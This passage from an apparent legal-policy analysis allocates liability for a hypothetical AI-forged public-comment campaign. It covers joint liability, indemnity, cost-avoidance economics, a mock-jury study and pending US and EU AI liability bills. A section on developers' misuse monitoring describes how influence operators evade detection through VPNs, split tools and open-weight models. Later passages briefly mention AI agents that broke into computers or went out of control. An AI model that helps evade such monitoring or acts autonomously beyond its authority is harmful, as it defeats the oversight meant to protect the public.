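AB 316 may also have little effect on government penalty cases. It refers to AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", but the state often does not have to prove harm to anyone when it seeks a penalty.

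## How is the cost split when several parties are liable?

When a court holds several parties liable for the same loss, it must also decide how much each pays. The injured party can usually collect the whole loss from anyone who knowingly took part in the fraud. States disagree about whether a party that was only careless owes the whole loss or just its own share. The rule matters most when the main wrongdoer has no money, because either the victim or the other defendants must then bear that wrongdoer's share of the loss.

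Suppose the invented campaign opposed a permit, and its 8,000 forged letters cost the applicant $2 million. Suppose also that all four parties are liable, although the previous sections explain why that would be hard to prove, especially against the model developer. A jury assigns 5% of the fault to the developer, 20% to the consultant, 25% to the client and 50% to the platform, which has only $100,000.

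### Joint and several liability

Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. The applicant collects $1 million from the client, consultant and developer, and $100,000 from the platform. The applicant never recovers the other $900,000 of the platform's share, although the applicant did nothing wrong.

Under joint and several liability, the applicant can collect the full $2 million from any one of the four, and whoever pays can ask the others to contribute. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* explains that this moves the risk of one wrongdoer's insolvency from the victim to the other wrongdoers.

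When one liable party cannot pay, courts usually divide its share among the others in proportion to their fault. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, a California case cited by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), one of three wrongdoers could not pay, so the court raised the other two's shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. The last column of the table applies the same method.

| Party | Share of fault | Pays under several liability | Pays under joint and several liability, after contribution |
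|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | 50% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Client | 25% | $500,000 | $950,000 |
| Consultant | 20% | $400,000 | $760,000 |
| Model developer | 5% | $100,000 | $190,000 |
| Applicant receives | | $1,100,000 | $2,000,000 |

The developer's $190,000 share is more than 3,000 times the $60 it earned from the campaign. If the applicant sues only the developer, the developer must pay $2 million and then pursue the others for their shares. Nobody has publicly identified the client behind the Southern California emails. If the developer could not find the client and the consultant was bankrupt, the developer would bear $1.9 million.

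Contribution divides a loss among wrongdoers, while indemnity traditionally shifts all of it from one to another. California has blurred this distinction since *American Motorcycle Association v. Superior Court* (1978), which allowed partial indemnity in proportion to fault.

Joint liability requires an indivisible injury, which a court cannot sensibly split by cause. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* gives the example of two hunters who accidentally shoot the same person, when either shot alone would have been fatal. A forged letter is similar if the consultant ordered it, the model wrote it and the platform sent it. The lead generators of 2017 mostly forged separate batches, so a person whose name one of them used would have no obvious claim against the others. But an agency that misjudged public opinion because of the combined batches suffered a single injury.

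These rules divide damages, but a court normally sets a separate penalty for each violator, and one company's payment does not reduce another's. Disgorgement is also usually limited to what each party gained, though in *Liu v. SEC* (2020), a securities fraud case, the U.S. Supreme Court left room for joint liability when partners commit the wrong together.

### When one party acted deliberately

Under section 12 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000), someone who commits an intentional tort, meaning a deliberate civil wrong, is jointly and severally liable for the whole of an indivisible injury, even in a state that otherwise uses several liability. If the platform's manager saw that 8,000 records showed no consent and sent the letters anyway, the platform would probably owe the full $2 million, but this would not help the applicant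 much because the platform has only $100,000.

Under Section 14, a person who carelessly failed to protect the victim from "the specific risk of an intentional tort" owes the deliberate wrongdoer's share as well as their own. The victim can therefore sometimes recover that share from someone with more money. If the client had a duty to check for forged consent and neglected it, the client would owe its own 25% plus the platform's 50%, or $1.5 million.

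The developer has a better argument that section 14 does not apply. In one of the Restatement's examples, a driver deliberately rams another car, whose defective airbag fails to inflate. The rammed car's manufacturer owes only its own share, because it had a duty to guard against crashes in general and not against deliberate attacks. Similarly, a general duty to make a model safe is not a duty to prevent forged letters. A developer that had received a detailed warning about one campaign would find this harder to argue.

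Courts disagree about section 14. The Indiana Office of Court Services' *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013) summarises a case in which the owner of business premises failed to protect a customer from a foreseeable crime. The customer's estate wanted the owner to pay the criminal's share too. Indiana's Supreme Court refused, partly because under the state's fault statute a defendant who pays more than its share cannot recover the excess from the others. But it said a jury could still assign more fault to a careless owner than to the criminal. Alaska, Idaho and North Dakota also let careless defendants pay only their own share in such cases. Courts in Kansas, Florida and Tennessee, however, have refused to let them reduce what they owe because of a crime they should have prevented.

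In two other cases, the defendant could have stopped someone else's deliberate wrong. In *Slack v. Farmers Insurance Exchange* (2000), an insurer sent a patient to a doctor whom an earlier patient had accused of sexual assault. The doctor assaulted the second patient too. The Colorado Supreme Court let the insurer pay only its share. In *Tegman v. Accident & Medical Investigations* (2003), a lawyer carelessly failed to protect a client from a fraudulent firm. The trial court made the lawyer jointly liable for $15,067.25, but Washington's Supreme Court held that careless defendants were liable only for the damage caused by carelessness.

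Under a rule that compares careless and deliberate fault, a careless party can, oddly, pay less because someone else behaved worse. Suppose a client never checks its supplier's list of names, and the damages are $2 million. If the names are wrong because of a clerical error, a jury might give the client half the blame, or $1 million. If the supplier forged them, the jury might give the client a tenth, or $200,000, even though the client was equally careless.

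In Texas, a defendant normally owes only its own share, but it is jointly liable if its share exceeds 50%, or if it acted in concert with someone else and specifically intended to harm others (Bittle, 2023). The intent rule applies only to listed crimes, which include forgery, according to the Texas legal guide *Joint and Several Liability*. However, a manager who forged letters to meet a target might argue that they did not intend to harm the people named in them.

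Thresholds also make it matter who counts as a single party. Under Pennsylvania law, a defendant becomes jointly liable at 60% of the fault. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, as Nguyen and colleagues recount, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, which put the employer above the threshold at 64%. If the consultant in the invented example were legally the client's agent, a court could likewise combine their shares, for a total of 45%.

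The Restatement warns that dividing fault under these rules may be unsuitable in cases about fraud, defamation, invasion of privacy or a statutory right. Those categories include most of the claims that a forged comment is likely to produce.

### California's Proposition 51

California voters limited joint liability in 1986 by passing Proposition 51, which applies to suits for personal injury, property damage or wrongful death. Defendants in those suits remain jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each owes only its own share of noneconomic losses such as distress, humiliation and injury to reputation.

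The California Supreme Court held in *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020) that deliberate wrongdoers cannot use this limit. Sheriff's deputies had pinned Darren Burley face down in 2012, and he died 10 days later. A jury set the noneconomic damages at $8 million. It found that one deputy, David Aviles, had used unreasonable force and bore 20% of the responsibility, and it assigned 40% to the other deputies and 40% to Burley. An appeals court limited Aviles's liability to his own share of $1.6 million, but the Supreme Court held him liable for the full $8 million.

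The court relied on the measure's reference to actions "based upon principles of comparative fault". California courts had developed those principles for careless and strictly liable defendants, and had consistently refused to let deliberate wrongdoers benefit from them. In *Allen v. Sundean* (1982), for example, a land developer had hidden facts about a property later damaged by a landslide, and the appeals court refused to divide the damages for this fraud between the developer and a careless co-defendant. California law also denies contribution to anyone who intentionally injured the victim, so a platform that knowingly forged letters might have to pay all the damages without recovering any from a careless client.

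Proposition 51 would probably not apply to the permit applicant's claim, which is for lost business. If all four parties were liable, each would owe the full $2 million, even one that had only been careless.

Damages for distress to the people named on the letters could be split differently. If each of the 8,000 won $250, the total would also be $2 million. If a court treated their claims as personal injury claims, a careless client with 25% of the fault would owe $500,000, while a platform that knew about the forgeries would owe the full amount. In *B.B.*, the court left open whether a careless defendant can pay less because someone else acted deliberately. A California appeals court had allowed this in *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), where a bar with poor lighting and security owed only its 20% share after an attack in its car park.

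### What contracts can and cannot shift

Companies can also agree in advance who will pay. In their standard terms for business customers in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to defend customers against claims that the developers' services infringed intellectual property. In return, customers had to cover third-party claims that arose from using the service in breach of the developer's usage policies. Both developers' usage policies prohibited impersonating people without their consent. A platform that used either company's model to forge letters would therefore have promised to pay the developer's costs if a victim sued.

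A platform can put a similar clause in its own contract. A customer that uploads a list of names might have to promise that everyone on it has agreed, and to pay if that is false. This helps the platform if the customer lied, but not if the platform supplied the names.

These promises do not bind the victim, so the permit applicant can still sue the developer, which must then try to recover the money from the platform. The developer cannot recover much if the platform has already paid its $100,000 to the applicant. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a developer and the company deploying its model can settle their shares by contract, because both are likely to be corporations that can negotiate. That is more realistic for a large software company than for a small advocacy platform, which generally has to accept the developer's standard terms.

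California law also limits how far a contract can shift liability. Section 1668 of the Civil Code invalidates contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury to others. Under section 533 of the Insurance Code, an insurer does not cover a loss that the insured caused wilfully. A platform that deliberately forged letters could not count on its insurer to pay, so victims of the most serious wrongdoing are the most likely to face a defendant who cannot pay.

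Contracts may be more useful for preventing forgery. Besides demanding proof of consent, a client could reserve the right to contact a sample of the senders and hold back part of the fee until it has done so. In the invented example, if the client held back a quarter of the platform's $120,000 fee and the sample revealed forgeries, the platform would lose $30,000 without anyone having to sue.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

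Economists judge liability rules partly by whether they encourage worthwhile precautions. The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is careless if it fails to take a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < PL.

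Suppose the invented campaign is certain to cause the $2 million loss if no one takes precautions. The platform could spend $20,000 on checking consent, which would prevent 90% of the harm. The developer could spend $200,000 on monitoring its customers, which would prevent 30% of any remaining harm.

Monitoring costs $200,000. If the platform does nothing, monitoring is worthwhile because it prevents $600,000 of harm. Once the platform checks consent, only $200,000 of harm remains, and monitoring would prevent $60,000 of it, which is less than it costs.

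| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Developer monitors | $200,000 | $1,400,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Platform checks consent | $20,000 | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Both | $220,000 | $140,000 | $360,000 |

The platform is the cheapest cost avoider, Guido Calabresi's term in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. It spends about 1 cent for each dollar of harm it prevents, while the developer spends 33 cents. Dillbary, citing work by William Landes and Richard Posner, notes that in such cases only the cheapest avoider needs to take care. A court can encourage this by holding both liable and then using indemnity to move the loss to the cheapest avoider. Here the developer would pay the applicant if necessary and recover the money from the platform.

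These results depend on the assumptions. If the checks prevented less than two-thirds of the harm, monitoring would be worth adding. In the previous section's example, a forger defeated a quarter of the confirmation emails by supplying addresses it controlled. If the checks prevented 75% of the harm, monitoring would still be too expensive for this one campaign.

Monitoring looks better if the $200,000 covers many campaigns. Even if every platform checked consent, monitoring would prevent $60,000 of harm per fraudulent campaign, so it would recover its cost after four of them. It looks worse if few campaigns are fraudulent. If only one campaign in 20 were fraudulent, the average harm from a campaign would be $100,000. Consent checks would prevent $90,000 of that for $20,000, but monitoring a single campaign would prevent at most $30,000 for $200,000.

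The largest assumption is that the platform is honest. If the platform invents supporters to meet its target, its own consent checks will not expose the fraud. The client could pay an independent auditor to do the checks, and the developer's monitoring becomes more valuable if nobody else is checking.

### When the platform cannot pay

A platform with few assets may skip even a cheap precaution. Steven Shavell explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a person who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause has less reason to prevent it, because a court cannot take money they do not have.

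Suppose the platform has a 10% chance of being sued successfully. If it could pay the full $2 million, its expected loss would be $200,000, so spending $20,000 on checks would be worthwhile. With only $100,000 in assets, its expected loss is $10,000, so it saves money by not checking. The checks would be worthwhile if it had more than $200,000 in assets, or if its chance of being sued successfully were above 20%.

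Even this calculation assumes that checking protects the platform from liability, as it might under a negligence rule. Under strict liability, the platform could have less incentive to check. The checks would still leave $200,000 of harm, and a successful lawsuit over that harm would take all of the platform's $100,000. Checking would therefore save the platform money only if it also made a lawsuit less likely.

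The way the client pays can further discourage the platform from checking letters. In the invented example, the platform receives $6 a letter. If it is paid only for letters it sends, removing 90% of the 8,000 forgeries costs it $43,200 in fees, on top of the $20,000 for checking. Losing those fees matters to the platform but is no loss to society, since nobody benefits from paying for a forged letter.

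Making the client liable as well can solve much of this problem. Suppose the client can afford the whole loss and also faces a 10% chance of having to pay it. Without checks, it expects to lose $200,000. With checks, it expects to lose $40,000, made up of $20,000 for the checks and $20,000 from the remaining harm. The client therefore has good reason to pay the platform or someone else to check consent.

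But the checks reduce what the client might owe by $1.8 million, so paying $20,000 for them is worthwhile only if the chance of a successful claim is above about 1.1%. The chance could fall below that if the client hides its involvement by working through a consultant. Requiring campaigns to name their funders would make the client easier to find, and so make its liability more effective.

If the developer were instead liable for the whole loss, monitoring would cost it $200,000 but reduce its expected loss only from $200,000 to $140,000, at the same 10% chance of a successful claim. The developer would do better to insist that the platform check consent or buy insurance. It could also refuse the business, but that would block the 12,000 genuine letters too unless the platform found another supplier.

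Lawmakers could instead require the platform to hold insurance or post a bond (money set aside for claims). In California, insurance would not cover deliberate forgery, but a bond could. Under a negligence rule, a bond of more than $200,000 would again give the platform a reason to check for forgeries. That figure does not include any fees the platform loses by removing them.

### What developers can see

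The developer's 30% success rate is only an assumption, but developers' reports on misuse give some idea of what they can detect. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI describes banning two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group's operators posed as Americans from various backgrounds and generated short comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. They probably worked for a private technology company whose clients were provincial governments in China, an arrangement much like that between a consultant and its client.

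Several clues exposed these accounts. The operators wrote their prompts in Chinese but repeatedly asked for comments in English, and used VPNs to get around OpenAI's block on users in China. They asked for code to automate logins on several social media sites, and uploaded work reports that described how to build believable accounts and avoid detection. OpenAI also found the resulting text and images in posts on X.

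A domestic letter campaign would give the developer fewer clues. An American platform would ask for English letters to an American board, and might combine requests from many customers in one account. The platform would have no reason to upload its internal plans to the model. The developer could compare its output with the board's public file, but neither a match nor a watermark would show whether the person named had agreed to the letter.

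In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), OpenAI says that it focuses on patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions". This approach makes sense for letters too, because one request for a pensioner's letter is ordinary, while an account that asks for letters from 500 invented pensioners deserves a closer look. In June 2025, OpenAI reported acting against comment spam that apparently came from the Philippines. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a commercial operation had used its Claude model to run more than 100 fake political personas for several clients. Developers can therefore sometimes find paid campaigns as well as state propaganda.

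But the reports cover only the operations that the companies found, so they can't show what share went unnoticed, and they neither support nor contradict the 30% figure. They also show little about how much harm the monitoring prevented. Most of the posts that OpenAI found in the June 2026 case attracted little or no attention.

Refusing a request may also achieve little if the user has other tools. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT would not help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) acknowledges that such operators may use different AI models for different parts of their work. Each developer might then see too little to recognise the campaign.

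Open-weight models are the hardest to monitor, because a platform can download and run them where the developer cannot see how they are used. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises locally run Chinese open-weight models, although the operators in the June report used ChatGPT. An ordinary letter to a board does not require the most capable model, so a forger would lose little by switching to an open-weight one.

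Monitoring would prevent less harm if it drove forgers to open-weight models. In the example where the platform does not check consent, monitoring prevents $600,000 of harm. If two-thirds of that harm moved to unmonitored models, the benefit would fall to $200,000, and monitoring would only break even. Consent checks do not have this weakness, because they work the same way no matter who or what wrote the letter.

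### How jurors might divide the blame

A jury often sets percentages like the ones in these examples when a case is about damages. In an experiment published in November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested how 199 mock jurors in the United States divided blame when AI was involved. Each juror judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping scam, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data.

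The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide it again. Finally, the participants learned how the law would turn their percentages of fault into payments, and could change their answers again.

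About 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one of their two cases. Of the answers that blamed it, 97 passed the study's attention check. When the AI was no longer an option, at least some of the blame it had received went to the victim, the user or both instead of the company in 71 of those 97 answers (73%). The study's term for this is "blame leakage". The 73% describes where the AI system's blame went, not how many participants reduced the company's own share.

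Part of this shift is arithmetic. Suppose a juror gives the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Removing the AI and keeping the other shares in proportion raises them to about 12%, 47% and 41%. One participant gave those answers, but another who began with the same figures ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user. After allowing for proportional changes, the researchers found leakage in 26 of 95 answers, or 27%.

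On a loss of $2 million, the participant who finally assigned 25% of the blame to the victim would reduce the victim's compensation by $500,000, and the company's share would be $600,000. If the company had taken on all the AI's blame, the reduction would have been $200,000 and the company's share $1.1 million.

The researchers also tested whether jurors would change their findings to reach a preferred financial result, such as by raising a company's fault from 50% to 51% if that made it liable for the whole loss. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed such a threshold after participants learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Across all the rules tested, results that favoured the victim became 3.9 percentage points more common (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6 points). One participant raised a company's share from 10% to 51%, citing an assumption that was not in the scenario.

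Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could make companies and users jointly and severally liable when they deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. This would protect a victim if jurors shifted blame to a user who could not pay, but not if they shifted it to the victim alone, as happened in 23 of the 97 answers.

The experiment is only a rough guide to cases about forged comments. All four scenarios involved accidents, while comment forgery is usually deliberate. The study treated the developer and the deploying company as one party, so it does not show how jurors would divide fault between a model developer and an advocacy platform. Participants responded online, without hearing witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors. Some of the most likely cases would also have no jury, because judges decide penalty claims under California's unfair competition law.

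Most people named on forged letters did nothing that a jury could reasonably blame them for. A jury could more easily find fault with someone who ticked a box to enter a prize draw without reading what it authorised. In a damages case, even a 10% share of the fault would reduce what that person received.

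## What would the proposed AI liability laws change?

By December 2026 Congress had not passed any of the bills that would decide who is liable for harm done with AI, and the European Commission had withdrawn its proposal. Most of these proposals respond to chatbots linked to suicides, or to AI agents that break into computers. They focus on the companies that build and run AI systems, and few would apply to a client that only pays for a campaign.

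The American bills will lapse unless Congress passes them by January 3, 2027, when its current term ends. Two of the main sponsors, Senators Dick Durbin and Cynthia Lummis, leave the Senate on the same day.

### The AI LEAD Act

Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act on September 29, 2025. It went to the Judiciary Committee that day, according to wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act*. In late August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill's status as "introduced".

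The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would treat AI systems as products. A developer would be liable if the claimant proved that any of these caused the harm:

- The developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system.
- It did not take reasonable care to give adequate instructions or warnings.
- The system did not match an express promise about it.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if somebody was misusing it in a foreseeable way. This is strict liability.

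For fabricated comments, the bill's biggest change is its definition of harm, which includes financial and reputational injury and some emotional distress. Under existing law, a product claim against a platform that never asks people to confirm their letters would probably fail because nobody is physically injured. The bill would let the people named on the 8,000 forged letters bring that claim if they had some evidence of distress or reputational damage and could show that a reasonable alternative design, such as a confirmation email, would have reduced the risk.

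The bill may cover forgery without generative AI. Its definition of an AI system includes software that uses "statistical or symbolic models" or other computational methods, "whether dynamic or static", to facilitate actions. A program that merges names into a fixed letter arguably fits that definition, although it would not count as AI under California's section 8319.

A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, and a deployer is anyone who uses or operates one. The platform is the developer of its own advocacy software and a deployer of the model inside it. A consultant who logs in and has the software generate letters is a deployer, but a client who only pays is neither a developer nor a deployer.

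A deployer is liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system, or if it intentionally misuses the system contrary to its intended use and so causes the harm. Building an advocacy service on a general model is probably not a substantial modification, because developers expect customers to do this. Intentional misuse is easier to show, because the platform's manager knew that 8,000 people had not consented. If the model developer's terms prohibited impersonation, the forged letters were also contrary to the model's intended use. A platform that carelessly trusted a bad list would not meet the misuse condition, which requires intent.

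The bill otherwise directs lawsuits towards the developer. If the developer is in the case and can pay, the court must dismiss a deployer that has not modified or misused the system. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer is liable in its place and can try to recover the money later. This makes sense for a chatbot that harms its own user, but it suits forged comments badly. In a dispute over the model, the developer that earned $60 from the campaign would remain a defendant while an honest but careless platform would be dismissed. The platform could still be sued over the design of its own software.

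If both companies contributed, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that it caused. Joint liability normally makes each party liable for the whole loss, so a court would have to interpret the phrase.

Under the bill, individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue. Companies and public bodies are not listed, so the air district could not recover its staff costs, and a company that lost a permit apparently could not sue either. Only the US Attorney General could seek civil penalties, and the bill does not set their amount. Those penalties would also require a violation, which for a developer means causing harm to a claimant.

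Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* notes that the bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even over earlier harm. The bill could therefore cover lawsuits over the 2025 emails in Southern California if some turned out to be forged. The law firm warns that this raises questions of fairness, since companies would have to meet a standard that did not exist when they acted.

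Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog by lawyers who defend manufacturers, objects that the bill's sponsors cited teenagers' deaths as evidence before any court had decided who was liable for them. For fabricated public comments, the more serious objection is that the bill places liability first on the developer. The bill's best feature is that victims could sue over non-physical harm without proving what a supplier knew.

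Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act, released on March 18, 2026, contains much the same liability rules. It would also let people claim up to $750,000 for each work that contains an unauthorised digital replica of them, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The draft protects voices and visual likenesses, so a typed name on a letter would not count as a replica. Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft when the firm described it in March 2026.

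### The RISE Act

Lummis, a Republican, introduced the RISE Act on June 12, 2025. The bill would protect developers from liability in return for disclosure. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists it in the Senate Commerce Committee, where it was referred when introduced.

The US Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) would give a developer immunity from civil claims over its AI's errors if a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used the AI to serve a client. Before release, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification. The card describes the system's training data, performance and limits, and the specification contains the instructions that shape its behaviour. The developer must also explain the system's known weaknesses to professionals. It must update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new weakness, and can lose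 its immunity if a delay causes harm.

Most campaigns would fall outside this bill, because public affairs consultants do not need a licence. But many lobbyists are lawyers. Suppose a lawyer runs the invented campaign as part of a legal practice and asks the model for help with letters from real supporters. If the model adds a false story about a pensioner's heating bill, that could count as an error, and the developer might be immune. The platform might be immune too, because the bill defines a developer to include a company that sells an AI product under its own name.

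The immunity does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and state fraud claims would still be allowed. A platform that knowingly sent 8,000 forged letters could not claim the immunity.

Senator Cynthia Lummis argued that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI" and that professionals should stand behind the advice they give (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). That divides responsibility reasonably between a developer and a doctor who can check a diagnosis. It does less for people outside that relationship, such as someone whose name appears on a forged letter, who did not hire the professional and never saw the model card.

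### Ending immunity for AI-written text

Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in June 2023. It would have stopped online services from using Section 230 as a defence against claims based on conduct that involved their use or provision of generative AI. *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Senator Ted Cruz objected to the bill and blocked it. The bill lapsed with that Congress in January 2025. Hawley has since called for repealing all of Section 230, which Blackburn's draft would do two years after becoming law.

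Courts have not decided whether a platform keeps its immunity when its AI writes only lawful arguments and a customer adds false names to them. The 2023 bill would remove immunity in that case because the platform's conduct involved generative AI.

The wording could also remove immunity for useful conduct. A platform that used generative AI to screen a customer's letters for forgeries and missed some might lose immunity that it would have kept if it had not screened them. Lawmakers could avoid this by removing immunity only for content that a company's own AI wrote.

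Full repeal would go much further. It would expose a platform to liability even if it only delivered letters its users had written, and might lead it to refuse controversial campaigns.

### Bills about AI agents and impersonation

In the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside companies' computers, lawmakers turned to what agents do on their own. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm their agents cause, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

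A week earlier, Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The bill would not cover a forged letter unless somebody also broke into a computer to send it.

In the hypothetical example, a manager decided to send the letters, so a law about agents' misconduct would add little. Such a law would matter more if a consultant's agent made up the supporters without being asked, since section 8319 might not cover that. The claimant would still have to show harm, which is difficult if the supporters do not exist.

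The AI Fraud Accountability Act comes closer to addressing this kind of fraud. It would prohibit the digital impersonation of an "identifiable or imaginary individual", according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Most impersonation laws do not protect imaginary people. But a law about computer-generated impersonation may be meant for fake voices and videos, and a court might hesitate to apply it to a plain letter.

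### Federal override of state law

Other federal plans would stop states from making their own rules. This matters for fabricated comments because federal fraud law seldom covers letters to a local or regional board.

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework for Congress. According to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the framework would override state laws that penalise developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models, as well as state laws that restrict using AI for something that would be legal without it. States could still enforce general fraud and consumer protection laws.

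New York could therefore still sue a platform, consultant or client under its business fraud law, and California could use its unfair competition law. Section 8319 would be less secure because it does not apply to forgery without AI, so a defendant could call it a restriction on AI alone. California would reply that inventing residents to deceive a board is fraud with or without AI.

A state law that fined a developer for ignoring a detailed warning about a customer would also be at risk. The state could argue that it was penalising the developer's own failure to respond, but the developer would argue that there would be nothing to penalise without the customer's forgeries.

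The administration has since become more favourable to liability. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks support making developers financially responsible for their products' safety under existing law. This is consistent with the March framework if developers are liable for agents that go out of control but not for their customers' fraud. On that view, the developer in the invented example would owe nothing.

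Several drafts in Congress take up the idea of an override:

- Trahan and the Republican representative Jay Obernolte released a draft in June that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A state law about forged comments would probably survive if it concerned how people use models.
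- Senators John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill in September to make the most advanced developers design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The draft would override state AI laws, but nobody had published its text, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions.
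- Anthropic circulated its own bill, which Politico published on October 16. The Next Web reported that it would override some state laws, and that Anthropic called the wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The bill's federal powers also concern catastrophic risk.

*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a model statute, would require transparency from frontier developers and leave other disputes to the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. It proposes a three-year "national learning period" to avoid a patchwork of state regulation. Plaintiffs could still sue any of the four parties for fraud or negligence, but they would face the same difficulties as now.

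Supporters of a national rule are right that developers cannot easily train a different model for every state. Their argument is much weaker when applied to a ban on forging letters, because a platform can obey such a rule everywhere by getting consent from the people whose names it uses. If Congress overrode state AI laws without replacing them, a forged letter to a county board might be covered only by general state laws.

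### The state laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate the developers of the most powerful models, but they do not cover fabricated comments. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps create a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft.

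The $2 million loss in the invented example is 1/500 of the financial threshold. A forged campaign could conceivably contribute to much greater harm, as the dispute over Southern California's heater rules suggests, but several decades of pollution following a vote is not a single incident of the kind the law describes.

The New York and Illinois laws also address severe risks and impose duties on large developers. None of the three laws gives a person whose name appears on a forged letter a right to sue, and a typical advocacy platform does not train a model large enough to be covered.

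### The withdrawn European directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have applied to claims for damages under each country's own fault rules, and made one part of those claims easier to prove. A court would have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system produced if three conditions held:

1. The defendant had broken a duty of care that was directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
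2. The breach had probably influenced the AI's output, or its failure to produce one.
3. The claimant had proved that this output or failure caused the damage.

The defendant could have rebutted the presumption. For systems that EU law does not class as high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found that proving the link was excessively difficult for the claimant. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence, but only about high-risk systems.

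In a European version of the invented example, a permit applicant sues the platform. The presumption could connect the platform's carelessness to a false letter, but that connection is seldom hard to prove, since the platform's records would show how it made the letter. The applicant's main difficulty is proving that the letters changed the official decision, and the third condition left that burden with the applicant. According to the preamble, the proposal also did not need to cover damage from a human decision that merely took an AI's advice into account, which is somewhat like a board weighing letters before it votes.

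The people named on the letters would have been better placed to claim compensation under the proposed AI Liability Directive. It left national law to decide what damage counts, so someone in a country that compensates misuse of a name could have relied on it without a physical injury. The new Product Liability Directive covers only the losses it lists.

In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement between the EU's governments and the European Parliament. It completed the withdrawal that October. Critics had argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules already placed enough obligations on companies, and that nobody yet knew how well either worked.

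Axel Voss, the German member steering the proposal through Parliament, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake. Voss and consumer groups argue that victims now face 27 sets of national rules and cannot find out how the systems that harmed them work. Their argument strongly supports disclosure, but even with the presumption, a victim would still have had to prove fault. In a 2025 study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, Andrea Bertolini considered the proposal inadequate and recommended strict liability for high-risk AI instead. Bertolini's scheme would also usually exclude advocacy software, because EU law does not normally treat it as high-risk.

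### When a platform becomes a provider under Article 25

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on the "provider" of a system, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under their own name. A platform that builds AI letter-writing software on another company's model is therefore usually a provider of that software under this definition, without relying on Article 25.

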